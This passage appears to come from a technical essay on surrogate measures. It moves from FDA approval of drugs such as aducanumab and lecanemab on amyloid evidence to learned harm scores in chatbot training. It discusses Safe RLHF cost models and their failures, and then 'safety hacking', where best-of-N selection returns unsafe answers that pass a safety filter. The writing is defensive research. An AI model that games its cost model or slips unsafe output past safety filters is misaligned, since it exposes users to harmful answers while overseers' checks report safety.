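The line passes close to zero, as it should if a drug that doesn't change amyloid doesn't help patients. For a drug that lowers the amyloid ratio by 0.3, the line predicts about 0.45 points less decline. Results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. By the threshold test described earlier, a drug would need to lower the ratio by at least 0.18 before we could expect any benefit, and by more after allowing for uncertainty in the line. According to Chen and colleagues, the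 first antibodies, which failed, lowered the ratio by 0.1 or less.

The evidence is much weaker for any one drug:

| Trials used | Slope (points of decline avoided per unit of amyloid ratio) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All seven antibodies | 1.41 | 0.60 to 2.21 |
| Aducanumab alone | 5.57 | −0.82 to 11.82 |
| Lecanemab alone | 2.09 | −1.48 to 5.54 |
| Aducanumab, with information from the others | 2.17 | 0.05 to 5.69 |
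| Lecanemab, with information from the others | 1.64 | 0.16 to 3.17 |

The last two rows come from a model that assumes the drugs have similar slopes, a milder version of the bridging that failed with torcetrapib. Even with this assumption, Ren and colleagues found no clear relationship for the other five antibodies, including donanemab, which had few trials. They found a weaker relationship on a second cognitive test and none on a third, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for new drugs.

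Chen and colleagues, many of whom work for Biogen, are more optimistic. They report a correlation of 0.78 between effects on amyloid and on the CDR-SB across groups of patients on the newer antibodies. It rises to 0.84 without the high-dose group from ENGAGE. That group is the strongest single piece of evidence against amyloid as a surrogate, so one should be wary of removing it, but the correlation is similar either way. They still write that it "remains to be seen" whether amyloid will become a fully validated surrogate.

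Cochrane's reviewers reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 17 trials with 20,342 people. They called the drugs' effect on cognition and dementia severity "trivial" and recommended that researchers look for treatments that work in other ways. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that many Alzheimer's researchers criticized the review's design. It covered seven antibodies, including early ones that removed little plaque. Averaging those with lecanemab makes the class look worse, but it is a poor test of the surrogate, because a drug that removes little amyloid should do little for patients if amyloid is a good surrogate.

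The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ren and colleagues asked whether a larger effect on amyloid goes with a larger effect on symptoms, and for these antibodies it probably does. Cochrane asked whether the effect on symptoms is large enough to matter. A surrogate can predict a drug's effect perfectly even when that effect is very small. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen, whom 康 quotes, complains that the field has never agreed on how large a benefit must be to count as clinically meaningful.

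Gantenerumab can count for or against amyloid as a surrogate, depending on whether its two large trials are considered separately or pooled. Neither trial showed a statistically significant benefit on its own, so *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* counts it as a drug that cleared plaque without helping patients. Chen and colleagues pool the trials, find a small but statistically significant benefit alongside a moderate reduction in plaque, and count the drug as evidence in amyloid's favor.

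The benefit might also grow with time. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben* (2026) reports that lecanemab's effect may last five years, though Clarity AD compared it with placebo for only 18 months.

The FDA's guess about amyloid has held up better than its decision to approve aducanumab. Lecanemab's success makes it more likely that aducanumab did some good, but it can't replace the trial that Biogen abandoned.

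### How well supported are other surrogates?

Amyloid now has more evidence behind it than many surrogates that regulators accept. Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogates from the FDA's published table, all for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them (59 percent), they found no meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on a clinical outcome, according to *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses* (Craven, 2024).

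For the other 15 surrogates, the researchers found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairs of a surrogate and an outcome. The meta-analyses reported an R² for only 59 of those pairs, and 10 of the 59 had high-strength evidence. A missing meta-analysis doesn't show that a surrogate is bad, and the FDA may hold data that outsiders can't see. But the table lists surrogates without the evidence for them, and FAS says drug companies treat a listing as a sign that the FDA will accept the surrogate again.

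Many of these surrogates support traditional approval, which does not require a confirmatory trial. Wallach finds weak evidence harder to defend there than in accelerated approval, where patients have fewer alternatives and a further trial is supposed to follow.

The confirmatory trial for an accelerated approval does not always measure what patients care about. Ian Liu and colleagues followed 50 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2024 for conditions other than cancer. *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) reports that 19 had become traditional approvals, 28 were still accelerated and 3 had ended in withdrawal. Ten of the 19 conversions again relied on a surrogate. In seven cases, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original trial. Repeating a surrogate can confirm that the drug changes it, but not that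 patients benefit. Liu adds that after conversion the FDA can no longer require a trial, and that the company has little reason to risk one.

Cancer drugs have similar problems. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017 because they delayed tumor growth, and that the FDA later converted to regular approval. A third had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. Some of these trials may have missed a benefit, because patients in the comparison group could switch to the new drug once their cancer grew. But venetoclax shortened the lives of patients with multiple myeloma, even though it delayed the cancer's growth.

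### Reforms and the dispute in 2026

In 2022 a government inspector found that 35 of the 104 drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed their original deadlines. That December, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the agency can withdraw a drug more quickly. Under guidance issued by 2025, a trial counts as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date, and the label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

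Starting the trial early helps because, once patients can get the drug from their doctor, fewer of them volunteer for a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

Withdrawals have become faster. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it, because its maker appealed. When the maker of Pepaxto, a cancer drug, appealed under the new rules, the process took seven months. The FDA withdrew 25 cancer approvals between 2021 and early 2026, compared with six from 1999 to 2021. Some of this improvement began before the law changed.

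The FDA can still choose not to use its powers. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, because the drug raised levels of a missing protein, dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10 percent of the normal level to benefit, but the drug produced less than 1 percent. Ten years later its maker, Sarepta, still sells it without confirmation that it helps patients. In November 2025 Sarepta published results from trials of two similar drugs. The drugs made no significant difference to how well patients climbed stairs, but the company still plans to seek traditional approval for them.

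Complaints continued through 2026. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many post-approval studies the FDA had ordered were behind schedule or overdue. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval has been one.

Other researchers want the FDA to use accelerated approval more often. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study which found that most cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates. Accelerated approval at least requires a company that relies on a surrogate to check whether the drug benefits patients.

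DCRI's *From Survival to Significance* reports that even experts find it unclear how a surrogate moves from "reasonably likely" to "validated." FAS proposes that the FDA publish the evidence for each surrogate, review it every year and stop accepting surrogates that fail.

### Provisional use of a safety cost

An AI developer can take the same approach with a safety cost that nobody has validated. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot to score well on a new cost model, and the chatbot it would replace is known to give dangerous answers. Waiting would leave users exposed to those answers, so the company might reasonably release the new chatbot provisionally.

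The company can run the confirmatory test by randomly assigning users to the old or new chatbot, as CAST did with drugs and placebo. The test should start before the release, because once everyone has the new chatbot, no one is left on the old one for comparison. People should judge the harm, because using a second cost model to judge it would only confirm one surrogate with another, as happened in 10 of Liu's 19 conversions.

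The test also needs an end date, which the company can work out from how rare the harm is and how fast its reviewers work. If the old chatbot seriously harms someone in one conversation in 10,000, the company needs about 470,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. If its reviewers can judge 10,000 a day from each version, the test takes about seven weeks. A company that can review only 500 a day would need more than two and a half years, and would probably have replaced the chatbot by then. It would do better to test on the kinds of conversation where harm is most common.

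Before the test begins, the company should write down which results would make it withdraw the new version and what it will do if the result is unclear. Ocaliva, a liver drug, received accelerated approval in 2016, but its confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit in 2024. Comparisons with untreated patients outside the trial looked better, so the FDA left the drug on sale while it considered more data. Its maker withdrew it in 2025, after the agency found further safety problems. A stricter rule would end provisional use on the set date unless the test had shown less harm.

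Aducanumab suggests one more condition. If people have already compared the two versions and found no reduction in harm, the company shouldn't use the new version's lower safety cost to justify releasing it. The FDA wasn't selling the drug it approved, but an AI company usually decides whether its own product has passed. It should give that decision to someone who doesn't lose money or status if the product fails.

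## Learned harm scores in language-model training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known method of the same name for training a chatbot against a cost model. The method applies constrained optimization to language models, maximizing reward while keeping cost within a budget. Researchers were still extending it in 2026.

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a person choosing the better answer must weigh helpfulness against safety in a single judgment. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and safety separately.

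### From labels to a cost model

Seventy annotators first labeled each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. The annotators then ranked answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference. Separating the questions increased agreement, but the people whose judgments define the score still disagreed about a third of the time.

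The cost model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, C, for each answer. For each ranked pair, training minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for an answer labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The remaining terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

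### Updating the chatbot and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, and they call the result a "surrogate objective." They set the budget d to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. (Their own notation gives d the opposite sign.)

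At each step the chatbot answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. The algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the reward minus λ times the cost, then updates λ from a moving average of recent costs:

new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − d)

If λ is 1, the learning rate α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points over budget, λ rises to about 1.08. Because the formula changes the logarithm of λ, the penalty can shrink but never reaches zero. Another penalty discourages the chatbot from moving far from its starting point, which keeps its answers fairly similar to those the cost model learned from.

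Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, high weights reduced helpfulness, low weights reduced safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

### Three rounds of training

They ran the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each round, they collected answers from the newest version of the chatbot, had the annotators label them, and trained new reward and cost models before training the chatbot again.

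As training went on, the chatbot learned to handle most of the original dangerous prompts safely, so further training on them would have improved it little. From the second round, researchers therefore attacked the chatbot, a practice called red-teaming, and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set. The cost model also needed new labels, because a cost model trained only on an old chatbot's answers may misjudge a new one's.

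The later cost models also had a harder task, and they were less accurate. The first-round model classified 95.6 percent of test answers correctly, compared with 84.5 percent in the second round and 85.9 percent in the third.

Even so, the annotators judged only 2.45 percent of the final chatbot's answers harmful, compared with 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's. In direct comparisons, the final chatbot gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer its answer to Alpaca's about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

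The drop that annotators saw is good evidence that the chatbot had not mainly learned to exploit the cost model's errors, because they judged its answers after it had trained against that model. But they used the same 14 categories as before and looked at one answer at a time. Some confirmatory drug trials had a similar limitation, because they measured the original surrogate again.

### An average can hide harmful answers

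Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, which meets a budget of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation." They took a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although the cost model rated nearly half of its answers unsafe, and trained it further under the average constraint. The model kept giving many unsafe answers because a constraint that is already satisfied does not push training to reduce them.

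The scale of the scores makes the problem worse. Because of the label terms in the loss, σ(C) is roughly the chance that annotators would call an answer harmful. Lowering a safe answer's score from −5 to −10 reduces that chance from 0.7 percent to almost nothing. But it also lets another answer's score rise from −2.5 to +2.5 without changing the average, and that answer's chance of being called harmful rises from 8 percent to 92 percent. As with the answers scored 1 to 3 earlier, averaging the estimated risks instead of the scores would prevent most of this.

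Peng and colleagues' solution, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero. The ten answers then average 0.8, and the average can reach zero only if every answer scores zero or less. They prove that this is equivalent to the original limit on each answer if the penalty weight can grow without bound. In their experiments, the number of unsafe answers fell even when the model had started within budget. However, they count an answer as unsafe only if the cost model gives it a positive score, so a dangerous answer that scores −3 counts as safe.

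### Errors in the cost model

A cost model that does well on test answers may still fail during training, when the chatbot can learn to give unfamiliar answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the chatbot replied that this takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this reply as unsafe. It did the same with a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical."

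Researchers trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 answers that people had labeled safe or unsafe but not ranked. They used it to train a new chatbot, CS-RLHF. They then used both the original and replacement cost models to score answers from CS-RLHF and the earlier chatbot to 1,000 prompts. Human experts checked the answers that each cost model had passed as safe.

| Chatbot | Cost model | Answers passed as safe | Passed answers that experts judged unsafe |
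|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The older cost model flagged many safe answers as unsafe. Experts judged at least 714 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's answers safe, but its own cost model rated only 94 as safe. This is surprising because the chatbot was trained to satisfy that same cost model. The test prompts included many disguised attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

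The new cost model recognized far more of the safe answers, so it raised fewer of the false alarms that make a chatbot less useful. But the unsafe answers that pass are the ones that hurt people, and they made up a slightly larger share of the answers the new model passed.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the ranking itself. They argue that because five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels, the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. This criticism looks weaker against the loss that Dai and colleagues give, which includes both answers' labels in every comparison. The labels therefore carry more weight as the comparisons multiply, and ranking safe answers against each other should not push any of their scores above zero.

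*BeaverTails* (2023) introduced the labeled dataset behind many of these methods. It includes a plot in which a chatbot's costs, as measured by a static cost model, fall after training. As with the warehouse robot's policy C, a lower recorded cost does not rule out more real harm.

### Harm that no label covers

Even a perfect cost model would measure only what the annotators were asked to label. The 14 categories don't include insecure code, for example, or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over months of conversation.

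*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to things that an objective leaves out. In its model, the world has several attributes that people want more of, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. An AI system optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem states that if this optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could improve the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

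Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that revenue, quality, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero and start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. Optimizing the proxy raises revenue and quality to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so true value falls to 14.1. But if they start at 1, 1, 4 and 4, a total of 10, the same final state is an improvement.

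The second theorem requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that nobody can keep lowering one attribute forever and make up for the loss with others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimization eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that without compactness there is no such guarantee.

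In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem applies only if the minimum is low enough, and it might not be. For example, the system that started at 10 did better under the proxy because diversity and well-being could not fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and optimizing a proxy can clearly do damage even when such a limit exists.

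Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds when, in the best achievable states, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then can't reach the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. The second, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and any achievable state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than at the start. The system that started at 18 meets this second condition, because the best state with no community well-being is worth only 17.3.

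All these results concern the long run, as Neth acknowledges, and don't show how soon the damage begins. Safe RLHF trains for a limited time and penalizes drift, so it may stop long before an omitted attribute reaches its minimum. The theorems also assume that the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones. For example, if secure code takes more effort and looks less helpful, training for helpfulness could make code less secure without changing the safety cost. An unlabeled harm that has no such connection to the reward need not get worse.

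Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy over time so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth instead suggests stopping optimization when things seem to be getting worse overall, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Safe RLHF changed the proxy over repeated rounds, but only within the same 14 categories.

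### What the newer methods guarantee

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 offer stronger guarantees than Safe RLHF, but these guarantees all apply to the learned harm score. The evidence about harm itself comes from separate judges, usually other language models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses the risk that a model meets its budget only by luck. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains the chatbot under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint. It then uses the test prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the budget. If users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, the probability of returning a model that is truly over budget is at most δ, which the developer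 chooses.

With δ set to 10 percent, none of 30 training runs returned a model over budget. That is just enough to support the promised 10 percent limit, because zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. In a single run at each of five budgets, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 other prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

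HC-RLHF still constrains an average. If nine in ten of a chatbot's answers scored −1 and the rest scored +8, a test on 4,000 prompts would typically give an upper bound of about −0.05, and the chatbot would pass. The researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels. The comparison loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, so a budget of zero is hard to interpret.

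*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the new chatbot's costs would be no higher than a reference chatbot's at every point in the distribution, from the safest answers to the most harmful. If the reference chatbot gave ten answers that each had a cost of zero, the ten answers in the example would fail this test, because the worst has a cost of 8.

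The constraint they use in training is looser. It adds up the reductions where the new chatbot's costs are lower and requires the total to reach a set amount, but it deducts nothing where costs are higher. The nine answers at −1 would count as an improvement of 0.9 on average, and the one at +8 would not reduce it. Chittepu and colleagues say that such increases typically shrink toward zero during training. A developer can also give the worst answers more weight. If only the worst tenth counted, the example would fail because it would show no improvement.

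The cost model scored 97 percent of answers as safe when RAD counted only the most harmful part of the distribution, 92 percent when RAD used equal weights, and 93 percent for Safe RLHF. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini compare the harmfulness of the chatbots' answers to HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. The RAD version that had scored 97 percent won 29 percent of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 25 percent, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Two RAD versions that put gradually more weight on worse answers did better, winning 28 and 30 percent and losing 20 and 21 percent.

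CS-RLHF replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the budget. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the budget by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For example, with rewards of up to 10, a weight of 100 would keep the overshoot to at most 0.1. In practice, they chose a moderate weight by experiment, and the theorem applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones, though less than in Safe RLHF because the cost model's scores run only from 0 to 1.

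CS-RLHF had a much larger lead over Safe RLHF when its own cost model rated the answers than when people did. On 120 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving unsafe answers, the cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's answers safe but only 22 of Safe RLHF's. When people compared the chatbots on 1,172 prompts, they found CS-RLHF less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF less harmful on 455. The two tests used different prompts and questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but CS-RLHF was also trained against the cost model that gave it the larger lead.

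The most recent of these methods doesn't retrain the chatbot. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which draws several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times the learned cost. LARA first uses a small calibration set of prompts to find the value of λ at which the average cost just meets the budget. This search is quick because the average cost never rises as λ increases. The researchers call the same λ a heuristic for methods that steer a chatbot word by word. They also warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set.

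For one model, the calibrated λ was 0.6. A separate cost model scored answers as very harmful with λ at 0, much safer at 0.6, and only slightly safer still at 2. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of answers to the same 1,024 prompts barely differed across the three settings.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so they think it merged the two into a general impression of quality. They recommend relying on the learned models to check the constraint. But GPT-4o-mini did give higher harmlessness ratings as λ rose with one of the word-by-word methods, so it could detect at least some differences in safety. Raising λ may instead have lowered the learned cost without making the selected answers much safer. Human ratings of the same answers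 could help decide between the two explanations.

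## Safety filters followed by best-of-N selection

LARA weighs reward against cost, but a developer can instead use a safety model as a filter. The system draws N answers to a question, discards any that the safety model scores as unsafe, and returns the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. If no answer passes, the system declines to answer. This adds a safety check to best-of-N selection, which draws N outputs and returns the one that scores highest.

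Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, found that the ranking step can unintentionally search for answers that fool the safety filter. They call the result safety hacking, which means returning an output that passes the learned safety check but is unsafe. This can happen even though the method looks safer than training against a cost model, since the chatbot never changes and no step is designed to search for such outputs.

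### Contamination and amplification

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers and the filter passes 400, of which 390 are safe and 10 are unsafe. Wachi and colleagues call the safe answers that pass set A and the unsafe ones that pass set B. Contamination, their term for the presence of set B, comes entirely from the filter's mistakes. A system that picked a passing answer at random would return an unsafe one 2.5 percent of the time.

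Best-of-N selection picks the answer with the highest learned reward, so the result depends on where the ten unsafe answers rank. If one of them ranks first, the system returns it, even though the other 390 answers are safe. If all ten rank near the bottom, best-of-N is safer than a random pick, which would be unsafe 2.5 percent of the time. Amplification is any increase over that rate caused by the ranking.

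Unsafe answers can easily rank high because many reward models learn to score helpfulness. If someone asks for help with a crime, the filter removes most of the detailed plans, but best-of-N selection then compares any that remain mainly with refusals.

### A bound for any number of draws

For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same chance for an unsafe answer that passes. Now suppose that, among N draws, at least one answer from set B scores above t and none from set A does. The system must then return an unsafe answer, so the probability of this event gives a lower bound:

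P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N

The first term is the chance that no safe passing answer scores above t. The second removes the cases where no passing answer, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The inequality holds for every t, so we can choose the t that gives the highest bound.

The same reasoning in reverse gives an upper bound. The system can't return an unsafe answer if some safe passing answer scores above a level s and no unsafe one does, so:

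P(safety hacking) ≤ 1 − (1 − Ψ_B(s))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s))^N

In the simplest example, t is the highest score that any safe passing answer can reach, so Ψ_A(t) is zero. If 1 percent of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score above t, the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63 percent at N = 100 and 99 percent at N = 500.

More often, some safe answers will also score very high. If 0.1 percent of draws were safe answers that passed the filter and scored above t, the lower bound at N = 100 would fall from 63 to 57 percent. As N grows, t has to rise to keep safe answers below it. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if t can rise so that the expected number of safe answers above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing. Whether this is possible depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions,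 where the rare, very high scores are.

Averages can therefore be misleading. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze the same competition between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose both kinds have bell-shaped score distributions, and correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones vary more (σ_w > σ_c). Drawing more answers helps at first and later does harm. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly:

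N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a gap of 1 point between the averages, that happens at about 7 draws. With a gap of 2 points, it takes about 3,000 draws, so a developer who tested up to N = 100 would see only improvement. These estimates are rough because they ignore how common each kind of answer is.

### Why a low average error is not enough

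Wachi and colleagues prove that no level of average accuracy short of perfection guarantees that a safety filter will avoid the problem.

The proof uses a chatbot that can give only two answers. Suppose it gives the safe answer 9,999 times in 10,000 and the unsafe one once. The filter scores safety from 0 to 1 and passes anything at 0.95 or above. It correctly scores the safe answer 1, but it scores the unsafe answer 0.95 when the right score is 0. The two answers are equally useful, but the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher.

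The filter's root-mean-square error, an average that counts large errors more heavily, is below 0.01. Yet the system returns the unsafe answer whenever that answer is among the N samples, which happens with probability 63 percent at N = 10,000 and 95 percent at N = 30,000. If the unsafe answer were ten times rarer, the average errors would be smaller, but ten times as many samples would produce the same risk.

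As with the surrogate paradox, a measure can be right in nearly every case and still give the wrong result when someone acts on it. But the example also shows that a good filter offers real protection at ordinary values of N, since the risk with 100 draws is only 1 percent. The proof assumes a reward model that ranks the unsafe answer first, so it can't show how often real reward models do this.

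### A simulation

Wachi and colleagues next simulated a mix of answers like the 1,000 described above:

| Kind of answer | Share of draws | True reward | Standard deviation of reward-model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes the filter | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, passes the filter | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected by the filter | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3 percent with one draw to 99.96 percent with 8,192 draws. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, the value of an unsafe answer. Picking at random among the answers that passed the filter kept the unsafe share near 2.3 percent at every N.

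Of 8,192 draws, about 3,200 safe answers and only about 80 unsafe ones pass the filter. The highest score is typically about 1.5 among the safe answers and 2.6 among the unsafe ones. Unsafe answers reach the higher score, even though they are worth less, because the reward model makes much larger errors on them.

When the researchers gave safe and unsafe answers the same error size, 0.2, safety hacking fell to zero by N = 32, because safe answers really were better and the ranking reflected that. With an error size of 0.6 for unsafe answers, the safety hacking rate was 70 percent at N = 8,192. So drawing many answers is dangerous only if some unsafe answers pass the filter and the reward model sometimes overrates them enough to rank them above the safe ones.

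### The test with language models

For a more realistic test, the researchers took 714 adversarial prompts from three public collections and generated 256 answers to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and ranked them with Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF. They counted a case as safety hacking when the system returned an answer that Llama Guard had passed but a different classifier, from the HarmBench project, classified as unsafe. They then ranked the same answers again with another reward model, Skywork.

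| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers returned at N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe answers returned at N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| – no safe answer had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. All the percentages leave out cases where the system declined to answer.)

The last two rows show that the total rose with Beaver because unsafe answers were ranked above safe ones. With one draw, the system can return an unsafe answer only if there is no safe one to choose. This rarely happens with 256 draws, so the filter's mistakes alone would have made the system safer as N grew. The total fell with Skywork, which ranked the same answers after the same filter, so the difference must come from the ranking.

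The two reward models probably differ because they were trained to score different things. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness separately from safety, so little in Beaver's training data would lower the score of a helpful but dangerous answer. Skywork was trained on general preferences, which may include a dislike of such answers. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a drawback of keeping reward and safety separate is that nothing penalizes an unsafe answer once it gets past the filter.

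With ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, as the filter instead of Llama Guard, the rate under Beaver rose from 12.1 to 14.8 percent. The rise was small, with a standard error of about one point on each figure, but the split was similar. Cases with no safe alternative fell from 12.1 to 1.0 percent, and cases where an unsafe answer won the ranking rose from zero to 13.8 percent.

The ShieldGemma results show another danger of drawing more answers, since the system then declines less often. It declined 14 percent of the time with one draw but only 1 percent with 256, because it nearly always found an answer that passed the filter. As a share of all prompts, including those the system declined, unsafe answers rose from roughly 10 to 15 percent, a larger rise than the table's method of counting suggests.

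Learned reward also rose with N under Beaver, but GPT-5-mini, which graded the answers for both safety and usefulness, gave lower grades as N grew.

The experiment's main weakness is that it defines "safety hacking" as a disagreement between two classifiers, and no one knows which answers were truly unsafe. If both classifiers miss the same kinds of harm, the true rates are higher. If the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags answers that Beaver scores highly, some of the rise is measurement error. People would have to judge a sample of the returned answers to settle this.

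All the prompts were adversarial, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The theory also assumes that the system draws its answers independently and filters them once, but many AI agents revise their work or continue from their best-scoring attempt so far. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such adaptive search amplifies the filter's errors more strongly, because it steers new attempts toward high scores, but their proofs and experiments don't cover it.

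### Coverage control

One way to limit amplification is to stop the system from concentrating too heavily on a few top-scoring answers. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration with a coverage coefficient:

C = sum over passing answers of (probability after ranking)² ÷ (probability before ranking)

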